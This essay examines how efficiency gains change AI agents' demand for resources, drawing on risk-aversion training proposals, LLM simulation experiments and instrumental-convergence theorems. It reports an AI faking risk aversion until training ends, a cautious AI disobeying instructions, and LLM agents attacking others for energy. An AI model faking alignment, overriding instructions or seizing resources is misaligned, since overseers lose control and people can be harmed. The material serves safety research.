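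- In "resource lottery training", the AI chooses between real gambles, such as $4 for certain or an even chance of $10. Trainers reinforce the risk-averse choice, run the gamble and let the AI spend its winnings, subject to safety checks.
- They could also pay the AI during ordinary training, using a formula under which doing well at its tasks and maximising the desired utility function amount to the same thing.

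An AI might be cautious with $100 but reckless with the whole world at stake. Developers can't safely test the second case, but they could train on prizes below $1,000 and test on prizes of up to $100,000. The proposal cites initial experiments on language models by Zhang and colleagues, in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. The high stakes were hypothetical, since nobody can offer an AI real stakes that large.

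Another worry is that an intelligent AI would reason its way out of an attitude that makes it prefer a few hundred dollars to a slightly smaller chance of gaining the universe. According to the proposal, these preferences are odd but consistent. Nobody can exploit the AI through a series of trades, and if it rejects a gamble once, it will also reject a long run of independent gambles like it, which is not true under some other kinds of risk aversion.

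The proposal also identifies some dangers. Training for caution could also make an AI timid or unambitious. An AI that cares only about human welfare, and is risk-averse about it, might disobey any instruction that slightly raises the chance of a terrible future. The proposal therefore recommends AIs that follow instructions within set limits, rather than combining this training with the goal of maximising welfare. An AI that already had ambitious goals might also pretend to be risk-averse until training ended. The proposal's response is that risk aversion is an easier target than full alignment, because many different goals are compatible with it.

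The most important objection for resource demand is that a risk-averse AI still wants more. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts this, and argues that an AI with no interest in resources may be extremely hard to train, since many training tasks reward acquiring them. Risk aversion limits what an AI will gamble to get resources, but it doesn't stop the AI from taking them when it risks nothing and gives up nothing. The paper also suggests training AIs to work equally hard for a dollar whether they are rich or poor, which would remove one reason they might otherwise stop.

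Efficiency complicates the choice of α. Suppose an AI values paperclips, and its utility as a function of paperclips stays the same while it learns to make ten times as many per dollar. Each dollar now takes it ten times as far towards its maximum utility, so α rises tenfold and the AI becomes more risk-averse about money. According to the proposal, too much risk aversion can also be dangerous. With α at 0.01, the AI prefers a 51% chance of earning $394 honestly to a 99% chance of stealing $10, but with α at 0.1 it prefers to steal. Developers who choose a suitable α may therefore have to adjust it when the technology improves.

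### Language models given a ceiling

Experiments can at least test whether current AIs respect a plainly stated limit. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two older language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple simulations inspired by biology and economics. Each model played each simulation ten times, for 100 steps per run, with access to its full history of actions and scores.

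In one test, two models each had to keep a single quantity near a target, as a body regulates its temperature. Consuming a resource raised the quantity, and random changes pushed it up or down. Each model earned one point for every unit it consumed, but if the quantity was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the gap. Both models mostly succeeded.

When given two independent quantities to regulate, both models sometimes pushed one far above its target. In the most extreme published trial, GPT-4o mini kept the first quantity close to its target of 100 but let the second reach 10,978 above target. Its consumption grew during the trial. At step 99 it consumed 325 units, gained 325 points for them, and lost nearly 110,000 points for exceeding the target.

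Another test gave the models two stockpiles with diminishing returns and let them add ten units per step. A balanced strategy scored best, but both models tended to put everything into one stockpile. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku finished with 1,076 units in the first and 154 in the second. I calculate from the published scoring rule that its final step earned about 0.9 points for the harvest and lost 460 for the imbalance. A hint that balance raises the score improved the results, but some failures remained.

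These models lost enormous numbers of points by consuming too much. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including a tendency to repeat recent actions and a habit of maximising when unsure. The failures often began after dozens of sensible steps. The researchers published selected trials to illustrate the patterns and gave no overall failure rates. Much stronger models have also appeared since. Still, the results suggest that an AI can understand a satiable goal and behave as if the goal were insatiable. An efficiency gain would then have no predictable effect on the AI's demand for resources.

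### Shared and scarce resources

Other experiments put several agents in competition for the same resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model draw on a common stock that regrows if they leave enough of it. All but the most powerful models exhausted the stock, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was essential to sustaining the stock.

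Greed is only one possible cause of overuse. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a version of the test in which the agents are told how much they can all take before the stock shrinks, in case they had failed to foresee the consequences. In another replication, van Erven et al. (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that older models benefited considerably from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better without them. Models trained to reason also did better than general models of similar size. This suggests that the early failures came largely from poor planning, which better models can overcome even if their goals are no less greedy.

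In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave agents no goal. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid, where moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and agents that ran out died. They could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. Once energy was plentiful and the population had reached its limit, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled near the supply, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. The GPT-4.1-mini agents behaved as if they had enough. The GPT-4o agents' behaviour doesn't establish an insatiable appetite, because exploring isn't the same as acquiring.

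In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other source of energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, the two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in 50%, and the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. These percentages are consistent with a sample of just six trials per model. When the researchers described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%, so the wording of the prompt may matter as much as any settled preference.

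An agent that needs energy won't necessarily pursue it. Euronews (2026) reported on a 15-day simulation in which agents had to earn energy to stay alive. Those running on ChatGPT-5 Mini neglected their own survival and all died within seven days.

### Varying efficiency and measuring demand

None of these experiments made an agent more efficient and then measured how much more or less it tried to obtain. The closest is a test by Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*. Five small language models lost energy with every token they generated and gained it by answering exam questions correctly. A model that ran out of energy shut down. In the standard version, larger models lost more energy per token. In another version, all models lost the same small amount, which reduced the energy used per token by half for the three smallest models and by about two-thirds for the other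 two.

When each agent was told to maximise its own energy, this change barely affected how much the models wrote per round. The published energy figures imply that tokens per round changed by between −2% and +5%. The share of hard questions they attempted stayed at 38%. But the two largest models, which had previously shut down after an average of 14 and 5 rounds, now lasted all 30. The largest used roughly twice as much energy over the whole run as before, even though it used a third as much energy per token. Rebound across the five models together was about 57%.

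Almost all of that rebound came from survival. The models didn't seek more work and had little opportunity to, because each could attempt only one question per round. They also had to maximise energy itself, so the experiment couldn't measure how much energy they would seek as a means to another goal.

A better experiment would give an agent a separate product to make, such as solved puzzles, and let it buy as much computing time as it liked at a fixed charge against its score. Researchers would then vary the number of puzzles that an hour of computing time could solve. Every run would last equally long, so that survival couldn't affect the total. They would record how much time the agent acquired as well as how much it used, because an agent might stockpile. For an agent that maximises its score, the curvature condition predicts these results when efficiency rises fourfold:

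| Value of Y solved puzzles | Computing time acquired |
|---|---|
| 2√Y | 4 times as much |
| ln Y | The same |
| −1/Y | Half as much |
| A fixed number and no more | A quarter as much |

Researchers could test Bostrom's argument by setting the charge to zero for the fixed number, since the agent could then buy unlimited time to check its answers. They could test Yudkowsky's by letting the agent hire other AIs, as long as they also counted the time those AIs bought.

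If the scoring rule appears only in the prompt, the experiment measures how well an agent follows instructions. To learn about goals that training has instilled, researchers could train separate copies of a model under each rule, without mentioning the rule in the prompt. They would then give each copy a faster puzzle-solving tool that it had never used in training and see whether it bought more or less computing time.

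## How better technology makes resources cheaper to get and more useful

The puzzle-solving experiment would keep the charge for computing time fixed while the agent became more efficient. Outside an experiment, the same progress would probably also give the agent new uses for energy and easier ways to collect it. Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would keep acquiring resources depends more on these changes than on efficiency.

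### More uses, lower costs

Bostrom considers a "singleton", an agent with no rivals strong enough to oppose it. He argues that the value of a resource depends on what an agent can do with it, and that mature technology lets an agent turn almost any matter and energy into something that serves its goals. The singleton could build computers to run its mind faster or for longer, create new physical or simulated lives, store backups or build defences. Bostrom thinks such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

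New uses can raise total demand even when each use needs less. For the agent with utility 1 − e^(−Y) and a fixed cost of 1 per unit of the resource, raising efficiency from 4 to 100 cuts resource use from 0.35 to 0.05. But if the same progress also gives the agent seven more things worth doing, each with the same utility function, all eight together take 0.37 units, slightly more than it used at first.

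Bostrom also argues that getting more resources becomes much easier. His example is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that repairs itself and builds copies of itself from the material it finds. An agent that can make one only has to build and launch a single successful probe, because the copies carry out the rest of the expansion. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources add little. In the one-agent model, easier acquisition means a lower c, which makes backfire possible at higher curvatures.

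Impatience may limit how far an agent expands. If an agent discounts the future by a fixed percentage each year, the present value of its gains in the distant future shrinks towards zero, because its territory can't grow faster than light allows. Bostrom replies that the present value of the resources needed for a probe launched in 100 million years shrinks at the same rate, "modulo a constant factor". That factor reflects the delay between launching a probe and gaining resources from it, which can be decisive. At a discount rate of 1% a year, resources that arrive 20 years after launch keep 82% of their value, while those that arrive after a million years keep practically none. An agent with that discount rate might spread from star to star but would have no reason to aim at another galaxy.

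Bostrom makes exceptions for agents that lack the technology to collect resources easily or turn them into useful equipment, and for latecomers whose rivals already hold all the resources within reach. Today's AI agents lack such technology, since they run on chips and electricity that people buy. Bostrom adds that an agent unsure whether it has powerful rivals faces strategic questions that nobody yet understands well.

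Even a singleton may decline to develop a technology. Bostrom suggests that it might have no use for the technology, decide that building it would take too many resources, hold values that rule it out, have promised not to build it, or fear that it would threaten the singleton's stability.

### The energy needed to reach other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, concluded that a civilisation in one solar system could send probes to every galaxy it could ever reach, using at most six hours of the Sun's energy output. They assumed only technology that known physics allows.

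Their probe carries a 30-gram replicator, which contains an AI and small manipulator arms. They defend this mass by pointing out that an acorn of about one gram builds a tree that makes more acorns. A fixed launcher near the Sun accelerates the probe, so the probe needs fuel only to slow down at its destination. The launcher turns half of the energy it receives into motion. Its power comes from a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which converts a third of the Sun's light into usable energy.

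| Rocket for slowing down | Launch mass | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches | The same with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
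| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probes without rockets rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down. The totals include two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, because some will hit dust on the way. Even the case that uses the most energy, with fusion rockets, takes only about as much energy per galaxy as the Sun gives off in 28 millionths of a second.

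The last column uses a cautious design for a self-copying machine that Robert Freitas published in 1980. That machine is about 17 million times as heavy as the 30-gram replicator, and the launches take longer by the same factor. The six-hour figure therefore depends mainly on how small a replicator can be.

The six hours also don't include building the swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg would build it from the planet Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. A tenth of the available energy lifts material into space, and half of that material is suitable for collectors. This half becomes working collectors in orbit five years after leaving the ground. They beam power back to Mercury, so the machines there can lift more. Because this growth is exponential, most of Mercury's mass leaves in the last four of the 31 years it takes to dismantle the planet.

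Overcoming Mercury's gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If only a tenth of the energy used goes into this, the total is ten times as much, more than six times what the fusion launches draw from the swarm. The one-off energy use is therefore much larger than the title suggests, but the process collects most of that energy along the way.

### Heat, dust and decay

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the design. The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the density of dangerous dust. At the density they estimate, about 31 probes must set out at 99% of light speed for one to reach the most distant galaxies. If dust were ten times as dense, about 700 trillion would be needed by the same formula. They accept that expanding beyond the small group of galaxies around the Milky Way would then be problematic.

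The essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* describes a different problem, which is heat. Near the end of the disassembly, much of the Sun's power would go to Mercury, and a large part of it would turn into heat. If all the Sun's output became heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, but the most heat-resistant material the essay mentions melts at about 4,000 kelvin.

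The temperature the machinery can survive therefore limits how fast it can work. Suppose lifting the planet produces as much waste heat as useful work, a more generous assumption than in the original plan. Dismantling Mercury then takes at least 50 years if the surface can reach 4,000 kelvin, 850 years at 2,000 kelvin and nearly 14,000 years at 1,000 kelvin.

The essay also suggests ways around this, such as thinner collectors. Removing only 1% of Mercury's mass takes about 1.7% of the energy needed to remove all of it, or roughly 14 years of lifting at 2,000 kelvin. Asteroids have weaker gravity, but the whole asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass.

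The probes may also wear out. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* describes how, over long journeys, radiation damages materials, metals become brittle and solder joints slowly change. On arrival, the probe has to rebuild an entire industrial base, from smelting to precision parts, out of unrefined rock before it breaks down. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. It considers large self-replicating probes feasible. Both sources accept that condition, but nobody has yet built a machine that could show whether probes would meet it.

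In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes fly directly to their target galaxies, so two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star and copying errors have few chances to accumulate. But a probe may have to survive a journey of billions of years.

A delay of several thousand years hardly matters to a patient agent, because it is short compared with the travel time and the agent loses few galaxies by waiting. The doubts about replication are more serious. If no machine can reliably copy itself far from home, each new star system will still take a lot of resources to acquire, and Bostrom's argument fails because it relies on acquisition taking few resources.

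### Rivals who may have arrived first

If expansion is this easy, someone else may already have done it. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models waves of self-spreading technology that start in random galaxies and move outwards at a constant speed. If the waves travel at a tenth of light speed and the first ones could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one launch per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by now. At close to light speed, one per billion is enough.

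Astronomers see no sign of such waves, which suggests that the resources near Earth are unclaimed and that Bostrom's exception for latecomers doesn't apply. This evidence is weaker if the waves prevent new observers from evolving, because anyone who looks at the sky must then live in a region the waves haven't reached, however much of the universe they have filled. Armstrong and Sandberg add that we would probably not notice a single Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy.

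The possibility of future rivals can make expansion more attractive. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation content to leave the universe alone might still occupy it, because others could otherwise take the same galaxies and use them against it. It might place probes everywhere as guards and never use most of the resources. An agent's demand for territory would then depend on what it expects others to do, so satisfying its own goals more efficiently wouldn't reduce that demand.

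### A formal model of taking resources

Bostrom's argument is informal. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to show when an agent will take resources from a place it doesn't care about.

The model divides the universe into regions, each of which has a state. The agent holds a pool of resources, and time passes in steps:

1. The agent divides some of its resources among the regions and may leave others idle.
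2. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. It can always do nothing.
3. Each action changes the state of its region and may use up resources, return them or produce new ones.
4. The agent carries whatever it now has into the next step.

The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. It knows what every action will do and chooses the plan with the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally.

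A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that returns every resource it uses and also produces at least one new resource. The paper's example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. Because the definition requires each step to return everything it used, the example fits only if a step is long enough for the panels to generate as much energy as it took to make them. A *free lunch* needs no resources to begin with.

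The lemma concerns an agent that doesn't care what happens to a region and whose plan takes nothing from it. Suppose the region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the plan leaves idle. The agent can add the lunch without disturbing the rest of its plan, since it gets everything back. Its utility stays the same because it is indifferent to the region.

So if the original plan was optimal, at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region. This result is weak, because leaving the region alone may be just as good. A second theorem shows that *every* optimal plan takes resources from the region if the new resources let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could with any plan that takes nothing from the region.

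A third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. The agent still takes the resources if using them elsewhere gains it more than it could ever lose in the region.

### An example with two regions

Suppose an agent wants paperclips and its world has two regions. One is its workshop, where it can make one paperclip with each unit of energy. The other is a sunny plain, and the agent doesn't care what happens there. The agent starts with three units of energy.

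In this model, technology is a resource that unlocks actions. The agent can do nothing useful on the plain until it has a design for solar panels. With the design, it can put two units of energy into panels and get back seven. It then has eight units and makes eight paperclips. Without the plain it can make at most three, so every optimal plan uses the plain.

Now suppose the agent does care about the plain, and would give up six paperclips to leave it untouched.

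| Technology | Paperclips without the plain | Paperclips with the plain | Does the agent use the plain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 | 8 | No, it gains only 5 |
| Panels produce 10 new units, not 5 | 3 | 13 | Yes, it gains 10 |
| Workshop makes 2 paperclips per unit | 6 | 16 | Yes, it gains 10 |
| Workshop makes 4 per unit, but the agent wants only 10 paperclips | 10 | 10 | No, it gains nothing |

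Better panels make energy easier to get, and a better workshop makes it more useful. Either improvement can give the agent enough reason to use a plain it previously preferred to leave alone. But if the agent wants only ten paperclips, a good enough workshop removes its reason to use the plain.

In the cases in between, the effect of efficiency depends on the curvature of the agent's utility from paperclips. If that curvature is a constant η, doubling the workshop's efficiency multiplies the utility the agent gains from the plain's energy by 2^(1 − η). The gain rises by 41% for 2√Y, stays the same for ln Y and halves for −1/Y. So the condition from the one-agent model also determines whether efficiency makes the agent more or less likely to leave alone a region that it values only slightly.

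### Risks, rivals and regions left alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit for energy, which destroys the bit, or spend energy to change a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible. If it is indifferent to a region and there are enough 0s to change elsewhere, it burns all of the region's bits, or all but one. If it cares about the region, it sets some bits to 1 and burns others, leaving at most one 0. They conclude that the agent never leaves the region alone, whatever its values.

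That conclusion holds only for the goals allowed in the toy universe, where every agent values 1s and none values a region for staying as it was. An agent that scored a region by how many bits kept their original value could have a strong reason to leave it alone. The general model permits such goals, and the third theorem gives how much the agent would have to gain before it abandoned them.

The model also doesn't represent conflict separately. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that it can include other agents only if the main agent can somehow predict the outcome of its actions in their regions. If the owners of the plain destroy the panels, or defending the panels takes more energy than they produce, there is no cheap lunch and the theorems don't apply. The theorems don't cover uncertainty either. A plan that recovers the energy it uses nine times in ten and loses everything the tenth time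 isn't a cheap lunch, even if it gains energy on average.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects more broadly that a theorem that depends on detailed assumptions about regions and resources can only weakly support a claim about a wide range of situations. Tarsney still finds some truth in the claim that agents tend to seek power, and argues that it predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. Bostrom's singleton is such an agent, while an AI that rents servers from a cloud company is not.

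An agent may also refuse a resource that would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure to get away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent this refusal by having the agent place a high value on leaving the bank's region undisturbed. Their theorems can't establish how many AIs would have such values, because that depends on how people build and train the AIs.

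### Where an agent's savings go

When better technology lets an agent do one task with fewer resources, it can use the savings for other tasks, which economists would count as indirect rebound. Suppose an agent uses 60 units of energy to make a fixed number of paperclips. If it learns to make them with half the energy, it saves 30 units. It could use these to check the paperclips, as in Bostrom's 32-paperclip case, to guard them, or to run its own mind faster and finish sooner. If it uses all 30 in these ways, direct rebound is zero and indirect rebound is 100%.

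Indirect rebound is much smaller in households than in an AI agent, because households save money and mostly spend it on goods that need less energy per dollar. The agent saves energy itself and can put all of it to another use.

For some of these uses, extra resources soon add little. If each backup has an independent 1% chance of being lost, five backups reduce the chance of losing all of them to one in ten billion, so a sixth adds almost no security. But backups on one planet aren't independent, because the same disaster could destroy them all. Armstrong and Sandberg mention nearby supernovas and gamma-ray bursts as reasons to spread across a galaxy, and war as a reason to spread beyond it. An agent may therefore want distant places for security, even when security requires little matter or energy.

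Using up the savings doesn't by itself make the agent seek more than its 100 units, but the agent can also use savings to acquire more resources. In the two-region example, suppose a customer needs three paperclips immediately and the agent values filling that order above everything else. Making them takes all three units of energy, leaving none for solar panels. If the workshop becomes three times as efficient, the order takes one unit and leaves the two units needed for the panels. In the terms of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's lemma, greater efficiency has made the "cheap lunch" compatible with the agent's main plan.

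### Expanding when more is worth little

An agent may keep expanding despite steeply diminishing returns if the resources needed for each acquisition fall even faster. Suppose each new star system is worth a tenth as much to the agent as the one before. The first is worth 1, and acquiring it uses resources worth 0.0005 in the same units.

- If every system costs the same, the agent takes four and stops.
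- If each costs a fifth as much as the one before, it takes eleven.
- If each costs a twentieth as much, it never stops.

The value an agent gives up to get a resource can fall this way when it spends that same resource. Suppose an agent has so much energy that another unit is worth almost nothing to it. It then also gives up almost nothing by spending one unit on a probe that brings back two. As long as the agent always prefers more energy and can wait, it should launch the probe, however steeply the value of extra energy diminishes. Cheap lunches work the same way, since the agent only has to get back more than it puts in.

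Diminishing returns matter again when expansion has a downside, most clearly risk, that doesn't shrink along with the value of energy. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) argues that launching probes may cost little when spread over a civilisation's whole lifetime, but that the benefits may also be modest, since visiting many thousands of similar small stars would probably yield little new science. It adds that creating a vast number of probably intelligent machines could be dangerous, and that it is reasonable to fear this.

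An agent with bounded utility should take seriously even a tiny risk that its probes will destroy everything it has. Suppose its utility is 1 − e^(−AR), where A is its efficiency and R is its resources, with A = 1 and R = 10. Unlimited resources could raise its utility by only 0.000045, so it should refuse to launch if the risk is above about 1 in 22,000. If its efficiency then doubles, this threshold falls to about 1 in 485 million, because the same ten units bring it even closer to its maximum utility. For this agent, progress makes expansion less attractive unless the probes become safer faster than the remaining benefit shrinks.

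## Physical limits to efficiency and what an agent does on reaching them

In the last example, doubling an agent's efficiency made it much less willing to risk launching probes. But efficiency can't double forever. The limit may be close if the goal is to make physical objects. If a paperclip weighs one gram, no technology can make more than 1,000 of them from a kilogram of matter, and a factory that wastes a tenth of its steel already makes 900. The efficiency of computing can improve far more.

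### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

minimum heat = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. At 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

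Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains how erasing a bit produces heat. The laws of physics never merge two different states of an isolated system into one. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so the information about its earlier value has to go somewhere else. If that information ends up in the random motion of molecules, the surroundings get warmer.

Refrigerating the computer doesn't avoid the limit. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) considers hardware at 0.015 K on an Earth at 300 K. Erasing a bit then releases 20,000 times less heat, but even an ideal refrigerator needs about 20,000 joules of work to pump out each joule of that heat, which cancels the gain.

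In the cold of deep space, a computer with radiators at 30 K could erase a bit with a tenth of the energy needed at 300 K. But a surface at 30 K gives off 10,000 times less heat per square metre than one at 300 K, so the computer would need 1,000 times the radiator area, and therefore more matter and space, to erase bits at the same rate.

### How far chips are from the limit

Estimates of the remaining gap range from a factor of 100,000 to a factor of a billion, mainly because they measure different things. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* gives the lower figure for a single logic gate. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) gives the higher one for modern computers in general. Energy figures collected by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, show how both can be right:

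| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's minimum at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| Moving a bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| Reading a bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

AI chips can usefully be compared with the physical limit in arithmetic operations per joule. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume that an operation on eight-bit numbers erases about ten bits. That puts the limit at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly 3 million times their figure for current chips. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses a lower current figure of 10¹² operations per joule, which allows for memory traffic, cooling and idle time. On the same ten-bit assumption, the limit is about 35 million times that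 figure. Sharma warns that bit erasures and arithmetic operations aren't strictly comparable, so either ratio could be off by a factor of ten.

Current types of chips will probably stop improving far short of the limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that such chips can become only about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, give or take a factor of about five. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to hold a bit reliably, even the simplest four-bit multiplication switches about 30 transistors, and charging the wires between them takes energy too. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in AI hardware efficiency at roughly 40% a year. At that rate, a 200-fold gain takes 16 years and a 3-million-fold gain takes 44, though AI that designs chips could shorten both.

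Efficiency also depends on how fast an agent wants its answers. *Minimally dissipative multi-bit logical operations* (2025) shows that faster and more accurate operations necessarily release more heat. An agent willing to wait can therefore get more computation from each joule with the same technology.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A normal computer that adds 3 and 5 keeps the 8 and discards the inputs, so nobody can tell whether they were 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can avoid this loss. It keeps every intermediate result, copies the final answer, then runs the calculation backwards to return to its original state. In principle, it can recover the energy it used.

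According to *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (Frank and Shukla, 2021), reversible computing is broadly the only way for general digital computing to get past the limit. Engineers have barely started on it, and the gains so far are small. TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* reports that Ice River, a test chip from the London startup Vaire Computing, cuts power use by around 30% by reusing some of its energy. That is about 43% more computation per joule, compared with a potential gain of several million times.

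A reversible computer still uses some energy. It has to erase its errors, and Lloyd calculates that erasing each one takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, add that the computer also loses energy to a kind of friction, which doubles when each step takes half as long. An agent that wants to save energy must therefore run its computers slowly, and needs more of them to do the same work in the same time.

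Large computers are also limited by how fast power can enter and heat can leave through their surface. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) calculates this limit for a sphere full of computing hardware. If the sphere's radius grows fourfold, it contains 64 times as much matter, but a conventional computer can do only 16 times as many operations per second and a reversible one 32 times as many. An agent that wants more computation therefore still has a use for more matter, though each extra kilogram adds less. It could avoid some of this loss by building many small computers far apart, which would take up more space.

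### The most a kilogram can compute

Lloyd asked how much a computer could do if only the laws of physics limited it. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't change this limit. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer became usable energy, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. It could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits in a volume of one litre.

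Such a computer would resemble a small piece of the Big Bang, at over half a billion degrees. Lloyd estimates that ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

The energy in this speed limit stays in the computer, so in principle it isn't used up, but correcting errors does use energy. Lloyd calculates that even with only one error in ten billion operations, the one-kilogram computer, though extraordinarily efficient with matter, would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output.

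The same gap between efficiency and total use appears at more modest speeds. Sharma roughly estimates that the human brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, which would take 10 kilowatts at Sharma's estimate of today's efficiency. At Landauer's limit, with ten erasures per operation, it would take 0.3 milliwatts. An agent that wants one such mind could run it on almost no power. But the world's data centres drew an average of 47 gigawatts in 2024, and at the limit that much power could run 160 trillion of these minds.

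### When efficiency stops rising

While technology is still improving, an agent can increase its output, Y = A × R, by doing research to raise its efficiency A or by acquiring more resources R. A 1% gain in either adds the same amount of output, so the agent should pursue whichever gain takes less effort. As A approaches its maximum, research raises it less and less. Once A reaches the maximum, an agent that wants more output has to get more matter or energy, and it can redirect everything it was using for research to acquiring them.

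Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate that better software could make AI about 10¹³ times as effective, and that better chips could multiply that by another million. Using more energy could add a factor of about 100,000 on Earth, and a further factor of a billion if AI captured all of the Sun's output. Research could therefore raise output enormously before an agent needed more energy, but the agent could pursue research and more energy at the same time.

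An agent with a satiable goal stops once it has reached the goal, but the ceiling on efficiency sets the minimum resources it needs to get there. If an agent wants 10,000 units of output and its efficiency A can't exceed 100 units of output per unit of resources, it needs at least 100 units of resources. If it has only 50, further research can't make up the difference, and it must find another 50.

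Once efficiency reaches its ceiling, more output requires more resources, but an agent may not want that output enough to acquire them. The agent with utility 2√Y uses A/c² units of a resource that costs c per unit. If c is 1, its demand rises with efficiency until A reaches its ceiling of 100, when it uses 100 units. Its demand then stops growing, even though its utility has no upper limit, because backfire requires rising efficiency. After that, this agent expands only if resources become cheaper, as they might if self-copying probes collect them. If c halves, its demand rises to 400 units.

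An agent that only maximises a total, such as the number of paperclips, already wants every deposit worth mining, so reaching the physical limit to efficiency does not change its demand for resources.

### Withdrawal into denser computing

The futurist John Smart reached the opposite conclusion in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), proposing that all sufficiently advanced civilisations develop into "inner space", where computing becomes ever smaller, denser and more efficient. According to Messerly (2016), in *The “Transcension Hypothesis” and the “Fermi Paradox”*, the process ends in something like a black hole, and the civilisation disappears from view. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), Smart calls civilisations that stay in outer space "developmental failures" and expects them to be very rare.

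Signal delay is the best reason to take this seriously. Ho and colleagues note that light travels only 16 centimetres in one H100 clock cycle. A fast mind therefore has to be compact, and a computer at another star can't contribute to its thinking because every answer would take years to arrive. An agent whose goal depends on one fast, closely connected mind has little use for distant matter while it remains distant.

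The agent may still want to bring that matter to where it computes. Lloyd found that compressing the one-kilogram computer into a black hole would let its parts communicate faster, but it would perform the same number of operations per second and its memory would shrink from 2 × 10³¹ bits to 4 × 10¹⁶. So a denser computer isn't a substitute for a heavier one. In Lloyd's formulas, a black hole of twice the mass performs twice as many operations per second and stores four times as many bits, so even an agent that had moved into a black hole would have good reason to add matter to it. Lloyd adds that, without a theory of quantum gravity, nobody can know whether a black hole could compute at all.

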